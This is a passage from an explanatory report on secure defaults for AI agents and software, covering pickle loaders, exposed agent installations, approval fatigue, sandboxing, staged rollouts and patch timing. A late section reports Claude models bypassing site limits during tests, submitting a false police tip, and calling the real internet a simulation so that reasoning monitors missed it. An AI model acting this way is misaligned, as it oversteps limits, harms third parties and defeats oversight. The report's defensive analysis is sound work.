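The file format caused this. A saved model is an archive containing the model's numbers and a pickle, the same Python format that made the inference servers unsafe. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and an instruction can import any function and call it. A stranger's file could include an instruction to copy the user's passwords, and torch.load would run it while appearing to load a model.

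PyTorch also had a safer loader, which developers could select by adding "weights_only=True". It follows the same list of instructions but imports nothing and calls only functions and classes on an approved list, which is enough to load an ordinary model's numbers. While the option was off by default, it protected only developers who knew about it.

PyTorch 2.4, released in July 2024, was the first version to warn of the coming change. In November, the developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that PyTorch's test builds had switched to the safer loader, and cited an attack in which an intern at ByteDance had hidden code in model files. Version 2.6 made the safer loader the default for everyone in January 2025. PyTorch described this as a security improvement that would break existing code.

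Files that contained only a model's numbers still loaded, but files that stored the whole model as a Python object did not. Files with certain other data, such as NumPy arrays, loaded only after the developer approved the extra types. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes a function that lists the types in a file that need approval before the developer opens it, although the function misses types that the file creates during loading.

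*PickleBall* (2025) found that 219 of 1,426 repositories with models saved as pickles (15.4%) contained at least one model the safer loader can't open. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Some belong to Flair, a library that turns the safer loader off in its own code, so a developer who loads a Flair model gets the old behaviour without asking for it.

The safer loader has also had flaws. In April 2025, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) disclosed that a malicious file could run code in versions up to 2.5.1, even for developers who had chosen the safe option, "weights_only=True", early. Version 2.6 had already fixed this. MITRE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) records another flaw, from January 2026, that let a file corrupt the loader's memory and possibly run code. It affected every version before 2.10, and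 Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. CISA had recorded no exploitation by 30 January.

The new default is still a large improvement. Under the old one, a malicious file could run code without exploiting a bug, because the format allowed it by design. An attacker now has to find a bug in the loader, which the maintainers can patch.

### Reachable and vulnerable installations

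OpenClaw is an AI agent that people install on their own computers or servers, where it can run commands and use outside services. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports that the agent accepts only local connections by default and that its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote use, but many owners opened the agent to the internet.

Several companies scanned for these installations in early 2026, and their numbers differ partly because they counted different things. The security company Hunt.io looked for installations with a particular flaw (*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a scan by SecurityScorecard, and Constantinescu (2026) reported the same company's later count in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.

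| Date in 2026 | Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Reachable instances |
| 3 February | Hunt.io | More than 17,500 | Reachable instances vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 28,663 | Internet addresses with a reachable control panel |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 12,812 | Instances that an attacker could take over remotely |
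| 12 February | SecurityScorecard | More than 135,000 | Reachable instances |

Constantinescu describes the last number as a sharp jump from counts reported earlier the same day. The scanners probably found more existing installations, since 100,000 people are unlikely to have installed the agent within hours.

A publicly reachable installation isn't necessarily vulnerable, because it may still require a login and run a patched version. News reports tend to merge the counts of reachable and vulnerable installations. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* has a headline figure more than three times the 12,812 vulnerable instances given in the article.

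An installation can also be vulnerable without being reachable from the internet. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes one such flaw, CVE-2026-25253. If the owner opened a malicious link, OpenClaw's control page connected to an address the attacker had chosen and sent the owner's login token there. The attacker's web page could then use the owner's browser to reach the agent, turn off its safety controls and run commands. The default of accepting only local connections didn't prevent this, because the browser was on the same machine. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw shortly before its disclosure.

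Self-hosted model servers need the same two checks. The owner should test from outside which ports accept connections, and check which version is running. If the server requires no login, anyone who can reach it can use its processors at the owner's expense. They may also be able to take over the machine if that version has flaws such as the copied pickle code in vLLM and SGLang.

SecurityScorecard blamed "convenience-first defaults" for the exposed agents, but that doesn't fit well with Censys's account, which describes the default as local. Some owners may have ended up with a different setting by using a hosting company's template or following an online guide. Many people evidently wanted remote access, and the documented way to get it took more work than opening a port. The maker could build in a tunnel that is as easy to set up as opening a port, and have the program refuse public connections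 until the owner has created a login.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Asking the user before each action is a safe default for an agent only if the user reads the requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about this. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

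To test whether users pay attention to permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with Claude Code, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

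These figures come from a vendor supporting a product change. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so developers may well be more careful with their own code. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, but this is weaker evidence because most requests are harmless.

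Users also cannot judge some requests from what they see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The request to run it looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Of the 290 reports in that study, 80 involved users who had let the agent approve everything automatically, and 31 involved requests that gave the user too little information.

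Telling people about the danger doesn't seem to make them review agents' actions more closely. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after allowing for how much each developer used agents. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

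### From approvals to sandboxes

A sandbox makes most of these questions unnecessary, because the agent can act freely within fixed limits on files and network connections and asks only when it needs to go outside them. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026), from Cursor, reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two percentages measure different things in different groups of users, so they don't show which sandbox is better.

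Fewer requests should help users pay attention, but not by much. An 84% reduction would cut a session from 100 requests to 16, which is still in the range where about 17% of testers caught the dangerous command, so most of the protection has to come from the limits.

Vendors differ on whether to sandbox agents by default. Zed, a code editor, now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web requests by default. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company preferred a sandbox to very detailed lists of permitted commands, and kept an option for users who want to approve every action. In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on. Anthropic notes that this sandbox restricts shell commands, but not the agent's built-in file tools or any MCP servers.

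In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team customers. In this mode, a classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment (89%). Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the classifier's extra processing, which meets CISA's condition that default protection come at no extra cost.

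Auto mode did much better than the human testers, but it still let 116 of the dangerous commands through, so it is a filter rather than a fixed limit. A prompt-injection test is weaker evidence for auto mode. No attack succeeded with it on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any safeguards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

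A product can use both methods. Codex has an optional setting in which a reviewing model judges only requests to leave the sandbox and other actions that would need approval anyway. If the reviewer doesn't answer, the action doesn't run. A mistaken approval can still do harm, but the reviewer has far fewer chances to make one.

### Changing an unsafe default without stranding users

Suppose the office assistant's vendor has 2,000 customers using the broad version, which can send mail to anyone. The vendor wants to block outside addresses by default. It can do this in five steps:

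1. *Measure use.* Count the customers who rely on the old behaviour, not everyone who has it switched on. Suppose that over 90 days the assistant sent no outside mail at 1,300 companies, wrote only to a few regular partners at 500 and wrote to many outsiders at 200. The count will miss rare tasks, such as an annual mailing.
2. *Warn.* Tell customers which version will bring the change and what will stop working. PyTorch's warnings began about six months before its switch.
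3. *Offer the new setting.* Let existing customers try it early, and give it to new customers at once. For the 500 companies with regular partners, prepare a list of permitted addresses. An administrator should check the list, because an attacker may already have got an address into the records.
4. *Switch.* Start with the 1,300 companies that will notice nothing. Leave the setting alone where an administrator deliberately chose it, which means the product has to record whether a value was chosen or inherited.
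5. *Remove the old setting.* Do this once few customers use it. If some have a lasting need, replace it with a narrower permission.

If the vendor switched everyone overnight, it would disrupt 700 companies (35%). With the prepared lists, only 200 (10%) face a difficult decision.

Anthropic handled the fourth step in a similar way. It announced auto mode a week before the switch, left pinned defaults unchanged and showed users who had set a different default at most one message asking whether to change. Enterprise customers could wait, so that their administrators had time to review it.

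Usage counts can't predict every problem, so it helps to switch defaults gradually. While testing its sandbox, Cursor found that agents kept retrying a blocked command without asking for more access. The developers changed the tool's output to name the restriction that caused the failure, and the agents recovered much better. Cursor waited until after this change to extend the sandbox slowly to its customers. By February 2026, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in it.

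PyTorch hasn't taken the fifth step with its loader. Its documentation still recommends the old behaviour for old files that contain a whole model. But PyTorch provides two emergency switches for people who can't edit the code that loads a file. One forces the safer loader everywhere, even where a developer has turned it off. The other restores the old loader only where the developer hasn't specified which loader to use.

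A maker can also set a product to ask the user before it does something risky, rather than refuse outright. Another PyTorch function downloads code from other people's repositories and runs it. According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0* release notes, the function used to print a warning by default and now asks the user to confirm any repository that isn't on the trusted list. Asking causes less breakage than refusing would, but the evidence on approvals suggests that it will work only if users are rarely asked.

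### How safe defaults come undone

An error message can lead people to turn off a protection. When PyTorch's safer loader rejects a file, the message lists two ways to continue. The first is to switch to the old loader. According to the message, this is likely to work but could let the file run code. The second is to approve only the types the file needs. A developer in a hurry will take the first option, and it would be easy to list the safer one first instead.

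Instructions can be safe in one environment and dangerous in another. If Codex's sandbox can't run inside a Docker container, OpenAI tells users in its documentation to have the container provide the isolation and then start Codex with full access. Someone who copies only the last command from a tutorial and runs it on a laptop has no sandbox.

Convenience modes can turn off a product's protections with a single word. The Codex option that turns off all protections has a long name beginning with "dangerously", which warns users of the risk, but it also has a short alias, "--yolo", without that warning. Permanent approvals are harder to notice. In June 2026, 43% of the Claude Code users Anthropic counted had permanently approved every command that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores these approvals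 while it is active and leaves the user's settings file unchanged.

A maker can look for these problems in several places:

- *Its own usage counts.* Anthropic tracks how many sessions start with the permission requests bypassed, and found that the share of users with standing approvals was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This kind of count doesn't require the text of anyone's work.
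- *Public code and tutorials.* A search for the name of the unsafe option shows who recommends it and for what purpose. It would also find libraries that, like Flair, turn a protection off for their users.
- *A clean installation.* Someone can follow the official instructions and the most popular tutorial on a new machine, then test from outside which ports answer.
- *Error messages.* If many users switch a protection off just after seeing the same message, the message or the protection needs work.

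When many people turn a protection off, the maker should find out which task it was blocking before making it harder to disable. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant requests for approval were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. Once a default is workable, an employer can also enforce it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* lists settings the company uses for its own staff. They allow Codex to run only in its two sandboxed modes, so an employee can't select full access.

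## Deploying, updating and containing a system in use

Operators can change a vendor's safe settings, and they also decide what work the system does. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and the other cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advised organisations to give AI agents only low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggested checking whether a repetitive task is necessary before automating it. For example, a company can stop producing a weekly report that nobody reads.

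This advice is more workable if it means that low-risk tasks come first and the operator adds access only when evidence supports it. The agencies also describe how to increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases, which would be pointless if every agent had to stay on trivial work. Taken literally, the advice would rule out the office assistant, because nearly every mailbox contains something sensitive.

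### Widening access in stages

For the office assistant, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the assistant can do | Who uses it | What the operator checks before going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read calendars and suggest meeting times | 20 volunteers | Whether the suggestions are right |
| 2 | Read the user's own mail and draft replies | The same 20 | Whether test emails with hidden instructions change the drafts |
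| 3 | Move meetings inside the company | 200 people | How often users undo a change |
| 4 | Send mail to colleagues, and to outsiders after approval | Everyone | The same measures, for as long as the assistant runs |

The operator should give the assistant read access before write access, and allow reversible actions before irreversible ones. The operator should decide in advance which results would move the assistant back a stage. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

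A successful trial doesn't rule out an error rate that would be unacceptable across the whole company. Suppose the 20 volunteers each make three requests a day for ten working days and find no mistakes in 600 requests. At the 95% confidence level, that result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.5%. If 2,000 employees then make 6,000 requests a day, a rate of 0.5% means 30 mistakes a day. The company could tolerate 30 misplaced meetings, but probably not 30 confidential emails sent to the wrong people. The trial also doesn't test the system against deliberate attacks unless somebody attempts one, so the second stage includes test emails.

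### Checking permission at every action

Permissions that were right when an agent started can be wrong an hour later, because an employee has changed departments, a customer's order has already been refunded, or the task that needed the access has ended. If the software checks permissions only at start-up, the agent keeps its old access until somebody restarts it, which may not happen for weeks. If the software checks before every action but reuses each answer for up to five minutes, the old access lasts at most five minutes after a change.

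The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the danger with an agent that sorts an organisation's customer support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps using its stored approvals to call sensitive account functions. Because little separates this agent from the organisation's other agents, the attacker then reaches those that handle billing and refunds.

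A check at each action also has to cover the permissions of whoever requested it. In the agencies' example, an insider outside the privileged IT group asked the update agent to delete firewall logs, and it did. The agent's own write access was broad enough to allow the deletion, so a check would have had to include the insider's permissions to block it.

An update agent needs to change program files, but the operator can limit its write access to the folders that hold them and issue a credential for each job that expires when the job is finished. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends keeping agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log.

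The agencies recommend one central service that decides whether to allow each request. This makes rules easier to change, but every agent in the company then depends on that service. If it stops responding, the safe response is to refuse all requests, which stops every agent from working. The operator therefore needs a second copy of the service and a way for staff to do the most urgent work by hand.

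### Stopping, isolating and going back

The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but manipulated input may lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. They therefore advise that designers or operators decide when an action needs approval, rather than leaving that decision to the agent. In the refund agent, ordinary code can stop the run when a message fits two orders, a tool returns an error or the same step has failed three times. Each rule sends more cases to staff, so the operator has to count those cases and adjust the rules.

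One function can stop without stopping the others. The office assistant can still suggest meeting times if its mail service fails. Isolation similarly helps keep an attack on one part of a system from spreading to others. An assistant that reads strangers' emails should run separately from an agent that changes payroll records, with its own credentials and no direct route between them.

The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends keeping earlier versions so that the operator can return to one that worked. This restores the agent's behaviour but doesn't reverse what it has already done. If the agent wrongly moved 200 meetings, for example, the operator needs a record of their original times to move them back. The operator can't retrieve an email from an outsider's inbox, so irreversible actions like this need approval beforehand.

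An agent should not control its own updates. The agencies give the example of an agent that disables security updates because they require restarts and its goal is to keep a system running as much as possible.

### Which patches go first

The UK NCSC warned in May 2026 that organisations should prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes flaws that have built up over decades. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, advises teams that can't update everything at once to start with internet-facing systems and work inwards, through cloud services to on-premises machines. If they have capacity left after the exposed systems, he recommends turning to critical security systems. He also gives priority to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, especially on exposed systems.

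The NCSC also recommends turning on automatic updates that don't interrupt service, which leaves staff more time for the difficult cases. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that the agency considers some old technology no longer viable if nobody can secure it.

India's cyber agency, CERT-In, set more exact targets the same month, as Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* reports:

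| Flaw | CERT-In's target |
|---|---|
| Known to be exploited, on internet-facing or especially valuable systems | 12 hours |
| Critical, and exposed to the outside | 1 day |
| Critical, on valuable internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days |

These targets are much shorter than earlier ones. According to The Stack, the UK NCSC's 2024 guidance allowed five days for routine updates to internet-facing services and a week for operating systems and applications. The UK Department for Education's *Vulnerability management policy* gives its teams 14 days to fix critical flaws on virtual machines. Khaitan & Co (2026), an Indian law firm, notes that no statutory rule backs CERT-In's schedule.

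CERT-In's twelve-hour limit can be met by containing a flaw, which means stopping attackers from reaching it, as well as by patching it. Requiring a patch everywhere in that time would be unrealistic for most organisations, which typically take weeks. Many companies treat containment and patching as one decision, but a team can contain a flaw right away and install the patch after testing it.

The choice between automatic and manual updates depends on what a failed update would cost:

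| System | How to update it | What to do while a fix waits |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops and browsers | Automatically, in stages | Block the affected file type or website feature |
| Internet-facing model server | As soon as a short test succeeds | Restrict who can connect, or switch off the affected feature |
| Payment service | In an agreed maintenance period, or sooner if attacks begin | Isolate it from other systems and limit what it accepts |
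| Industrial controller | When the plant can stop safely | Keep it off the internet and control every connection to it |

Brian Blakley, chief information security officer at Bellini Capital, defends planned patching delays in Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance*. In his experience, a company doesn't take a payment platform offline just because its security team has found an urgent flaw. It weighs the chance of an attack against the revenue it would lose during downtime. Blakley recommends reducing exposure until the patch is applied. He also warns against counting a signed acceptance of the risk as a repair, because the flaw remains just as exploitable.

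NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) recommends identifying every system that can be reached from the internet and asking whether it needs to be, starting with administrators' login pages, old systems and industrial equipment. Operators who take unneeded systems off the internet before a flaw appears have fewer machines to deal with when one does.

### One flaw in a model server, hour by hour

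Teams may have only hours to patch a flaw. On 21 April 2026, GitHub published an advisory about a flaw in LMDeploy, a free toolkit for running AI models. *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), from the cloud security company Sysdig, reports that attackers exploited it in about 12 hours. The Hacker News (2026) gives its severity score as 7.5 out of 10, which is high but not critical. Under CERT-In's schedule, a team that sorted by severity alone would have had five days to patch it.

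Suppose a company runs 40 copies of a similar model server. Customers reach four of them over the internet, and only employees use the other 36. The maintainers publish a critical flaw and a corrected version at 18:00. A well-prepared team might respond as follows:

| Hours after publication | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | All 40 servers are vulnerable |
| 1 | The company's inventory matches the advisory and alerts the engineer on call |
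| 2 | The engineer confirms the versions and tests from outside which servers answer |
| 3 | The engineer switches off the affected feature everywhere and closes the four exposed servers to outside connections |
| 4 | A colleague copies the logs to a separate system and looks for signs of an earlier attack |
| 5 to 8 | The team installs the new version on a spare server and runs ordinary requests and security tests |
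| 8 | The team updates one exposed server and watches it for two hours |
| 10 | It updates the other three and lets customers back in |
| 12 | Attackers had begun exploiting LMDeploy by about this point |
| 14 | The team updates four internal servers |
| 24 | It updates the remaining 32 |
| 26 | It scans all 40 to confirm the version, then turns the feature back on |

The four exposed servers were open to attack for three hours each, or 12 server-hours. Had the team relied on the patch alone, one would have been open for eight hours and three for ten, a total of 38 server-hours. At the five-day limit in the 2024 NCSC guidance, the total would have been 480. Containment interrupted customers' service for up to seven hours, so whoever makes the decision at hour 3 needs the authority to do so.

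If the team read security advisories only at the start of each working day, it would learn of this one at 09:00, 15 hours after publication and three hours after the first attacks on LMDeploy would have begun. A company without staff on call at night can have software automatically close an exposed server when a critical flaw is disclosed in the version it runs, though some of those closures will prove unnecessary.

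If the logs show an attack at hour 4, the team has to replace every credential the server held and rebuild the server from a clean copy. Updating the server won't remove an intruder or invalidate a password the intruder has copied. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in at some point.

### An update that crashed eight million machines

Fast updates also carry a risk, because an update that reaches every machine at once can make them all fail together. CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, whose sensor runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent the sensors a new file of detection rules, and Windows machines that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, it had crashed more than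 eight million devices.

No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure through several mistakes:

1. A new type of rule, introduced in February, had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.
2. The tests didn't reveal this because they put a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st field.
3. On 19 July, a new rule required the sensor to examine the 21st value for the first time.
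4. The program that validated new rules assumed the value would be there, so it approved the file.
5. The sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's sensor lacked a bounds check, like the PDF library that copies an oversized image. The company added one six days after the outage. But the same bug would have done its customers far less harm if CrowdStrike had sent the file to a few machines first.

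CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor in stages. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that these went to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released detection rules faster because it treated them as configuration data instead of code. Even customers who had delayed new sensor versions could not delay the rules.

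Recovery took much longer than the mistake did. Aspire Technology Solutions (2024), a British IT provider, gave its customers instructions for machines that couldn't stay online long enough to receive the correction. Somebody had to start each of these in Windows' safe mode, and often had to find the recovery key for its encrypted disk first. A company that keeps its recovery keys only on machines running the same software may be unable to reach them. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again.

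CrowdStrike now tests each set of rules on a small group, then releases it to successively larger groups, waiting between releases to see the effect. Customers can choose when and where to receive the rules.

### Balancing the two risks

A simple comparison shows how long to wait between groups. Suppose the first group has the update and everyone else is waiting. For each waiting machine, let *h* be the chance per hour that an attacker compromises it, and *A* the cost of a compromise. Let *p* be the chance that the update is faulty, and *B* the cost of repairing a machine that it crashes. If a wait of *w* hours would reveal the fault, waiting is worthwhile as long as

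h × w × A < p × B

so the longest worthwhile wait is pB/hA. The number of waiting machines appears on both sides and cancels out.

Suppose that one update in 1,000 is faulty, that repairing a crashed machine costs $500 and that a compromise costs $50,000. Waiting then saves an average of $0.50 per machine, and the answer depends on the danger of attack:

| Machine | Chance of compromise per hour | Cost of waiting per hour | Longest worthwhile wait |
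|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop, no known attacks | 1 in 10 million | $0.005 | 100 hours |
| Exposed server during an attack campaign | 1 in 1,000 | $50 | 36 seconds |
| The same server after isolation | 1 in a million | $0.05 | 10 hours |

The figures are invented, but the last two rows show how containment and staging support each other. An operator has no time to test an update while an exposed server is under attack, but has hours to do so after isolating the server.

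In one respect, the formula understates the benefit of staging, because simultaneous crashes do more harm than the same number spread over a year. A hospital can work around one broken reception computer but not the loss of all of them. It should therefore assign interchangeable machines to different update groups.

For 10,000 office machines, a rollout might use these groups:

1. Update 20 machines in the IT department and wait one hour.
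2. Update 200 machines from every department and wait four hours.
3. Update 2,000 more and wait 12 hours.
4. Update the remaining 7,780.

The last group starts 17 hours after the first. A fault that crashes every machine at once, like CrowdStrike's, would stop the rollout after 20 machines. A fault that affects one machine in 50 would have a 33% chance of appearing in the first group and a 99% chance of appearing by the end of the second. It would crash about four machines by then, compared with about 200 if the company had updated all 10,000 at once. These odds assume that the early groups resemble the rest, so those groups need to include old models and unusual software as well as the IT department's new laptops.

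The rollout system also has to stop if too few updated machines report that they are working, because a crashed machine can't report that it has crashed. A system that waits for error messages could receive none and continue the rollout. If the operator goes back to the previous version, the security flaw returns, so the operator also has to restore the temporary block.

### A hosted model can change without an installation

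An update to a rented model can bypass all these groups, because the provider changes the model on its own servers. Blakley gives the example of a product that uses a model to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. The provider can change the model without the product's version number changing, and a flaw that ranked as urgent yesterday might then rank as minor today, although neither the flaw nor the company's systems have changed.

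Blakley's team pins the model version where the provider allows it. It also tests the model on a set of scenarios about important systems and known vulnerabilities, and compares the answers with earlier ones that people have checked. Blakley can't name an unannounced update that caused an incident, but he concedes that his team may have been measuring the wrong thing.

Like any pinned component, a fixed model version also keeps out improvements, such as better resistance to prompt injection. The provider will eventually withdraw it, and may change the filters around it in the meantime. The operator therefore needs to test new versions on a schedule of its own, before it has to switch. Security regression tests, which repeat the same checks on each version to see whether anything has got worse, could cover these cases for the online shop's refund agent:

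| Test message | Correct result | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary complaint about one order | The model selects that order and the right reason | Wrong orders and reasons |
| A message with a hidden instruction to choose a different order | The model ignores the instruction | How often it obeys, even if the gateway then refuses the payment |
| A complaint that fits two orders | The case goes to staff | How often the model guesses |
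| An honest complaint in unusual language | The model handles it normally | Unnecessary refusals |

The second row is the easiest to measure badly. If the operator counts only wrongful payments, the gateway may stop all of them, and the model will look unchanged even if it has become ten times easier to deceive. The shop would still be protected by the gateway, but it would have lost a layer of protection without noticing.

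Because a model's output varies, each test also needs enough repetitions. Suppose the old model obeyed hidden instructions in 1% of runs and the new one does so in 5%. With 20 runs, the new model has a 36% chance of showing no failures. With 300 runs, the operator would expect about 15 failures instead of three, an increase that is hard to miss. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so the operator should compare these results with logs from real conversations.

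After the tests, the shop can roll out the new version like any other update, perhaps giving it 5% of conversations for a few days and then increasing the share. To be able to roll back, the shop has to save the old model's version number together with the system prompt, tool descriptions and filter settings that worked with it, because a prompt adjusted for the new model may work badly with the old one. Once the provider withdraws the old version, the shop has to fall back on a different model that has passed the same tests, or on an ordinary web form and more work for staff.

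### Connections that are off until someone needs them

The operator also has to check that isolation works. In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during its own security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic also found fault with the models' behaviour, but believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

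Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment, with too few backup safeguards. Security tests now run without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's own API, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic's computing clusters now also block all outgoing traffic unless someone allows it.

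An office system needs the same verification. Before an agent starts, a small program can try to reach an outside address from the agent's environment and block the launch if it succeeds. This takes a second and catches a connection left open by mistake. A sentence in the prompt about network access can't reveal that mistake, because it stays the same whether the connection is open or closed.

In October, Anthropic reported further cases on real websites. It described most of them as models working around a restriction instead of stopping, and considered the impact minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. The company then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According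 to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the restriction will last until Anthropic can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and some evaluations have moved offline or ended.

Blocking a model's network connection is a stronger protection than monitoring, because a block does not depend on the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the case that concerned it most, because the model had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

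Many useful agents need outside connections. The refund agent has to get tracking updates from the courier, so the shop can allow connections to the courier's address only. A research assistant that may visit any website can't be limited to a short list of addresses. Its operator can instead run it without access to private data or passwords, and use a monitor that stops the run automatically, because an alert read the next morning comes too late.

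### Systems that cannot be patched

Some systems will never receive the fix, for example because the vendor has closed or the equipment has to run without interruption. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the security of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They found that much research assumes that people can inspect models and test them offline, whereas operators have old equipment, short periods for testing and models that only the vendor can change.

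They call a safer arrangement "bounded deployment". The operator limits the AI system's permissions, puts controls between it and its tools, isolates it, keeps a way to roll back changes and requires human approval for consequential actions. Suppose a water company wants an assistant to help diagnose faults in pumps whose controllers no longer get updates. The controllers can send their readings to a separate database, which the assistant can read without being connected to the controllers. An engineer who agrees with its diagnosis makes the change by hand. An attacker who deceives the assistant can still cause it to give bad advice, so the engineer needs to see the readings too.

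The same approach suits a downloaded model that a company has adapted and can't easily retrain. In both cases, the arrangement tends to become permanent because nobody revisits it. The Department for Education asks its teams to record why they can't apply a patch, which protective measures they won't take and when they will review the decision. It also wants the people responsible for the service to approve the exception and enter it in the service's risk register. Each review should cover whether to replace the system. The UK NCSC advises organisations to replace unsupported systems if they can't restore support.

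### Retiring the system

Switching off the office assistant removes its window from people's screens, but its tokens, scheduled jobs and stored notes can survive. The operator can remove them in this order:

1. *Stop new work.* Turn off the schedules and triggers that start the assistant, and find out which other agents or programs rely on its output. Otherwise a forgotten job may restart it.
2. *Revoke its credentials.* Cancel every token and key at the service that accepts it. Deleting the assistant's own copy isn't enough, because someone may have another.
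3. *Remove its connections.* Delete its MCP server entries, mail-forwarding rules, firewall exceptions and accounts at other companies.
4. *Delete its memory.* Include search indexes, temporary files and copies held by the provider, and set a date for backups to expire. If the company has trained a model on employees' mail, that model also contains their data.
5. *Check the result.* Try an old token and confirm that the mail service refuses it.

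The company should revoke credentials before clearing memory because a live token can do harm immediately. It has to keep some records, such as the logs that investigators would need if an earlier attack were discovered. It should move these records to storage that no agent can reach and decide when to delete them.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a registry of approved agents, which the operator regularly compares with the agents that are running. Services should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. When the company removes the office assistant from the registry, any forgotten token it had then stops working too. Expiring credentials also help, since a token that lasts an hour will be useless by the time anyone finds it on an old laptop.

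## Who must provide secure defaults, and how a buyer can check

Much of an operator's work makes up for choices the vendor made before delivering the product. Suppose the office assistant has 2,000 customers, and its vendor could make the narrow version the default with 1,000 hours of work, at a cost of $100,000. Instead, the vendor delivers the broad version with a hardening guide that takes ten hours to follow. If every customer follows it, together they spend 20,000 hours, or $2 million, which is 20 times what the vendor would have spent.

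Most customers won't open the guide. If 400 follow it, the other 1,600 stay exposed. If each has a 1% chance per year of a breach that costs $200,000, their expected losses total 1,600 × 0.01 × $200,000 = $3.2 million a year. These customers bear that loss, while the vendor would pay the $100,000. The figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact size.

Competition could correct this if buyers could tell an assistant with secure defaults from one with broad access, and would pay more for the safe one. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) lists users' lack of such information as one of the two problems it is meant to solve. The assistant with broad access also looks better in a demonstration because it never stops to ask for permission. Even well-informed customers would spend too little on security, because an attacker who controls one company's assistant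 can use the company's mailbox to deceive its partners.

### Arguments about the maker's duty

CISA compares software with the cars of the 1960s. People had known for decades that cars needed seat belts and better brakes, but change came only after campaigners such as Ralph Nader linked car design to road deaths. The comparison fits manufacturers' incentives better than it fits the remedy, because a seat belt suits nearly every driver, while blocking outside mail gets in the way of some customers.

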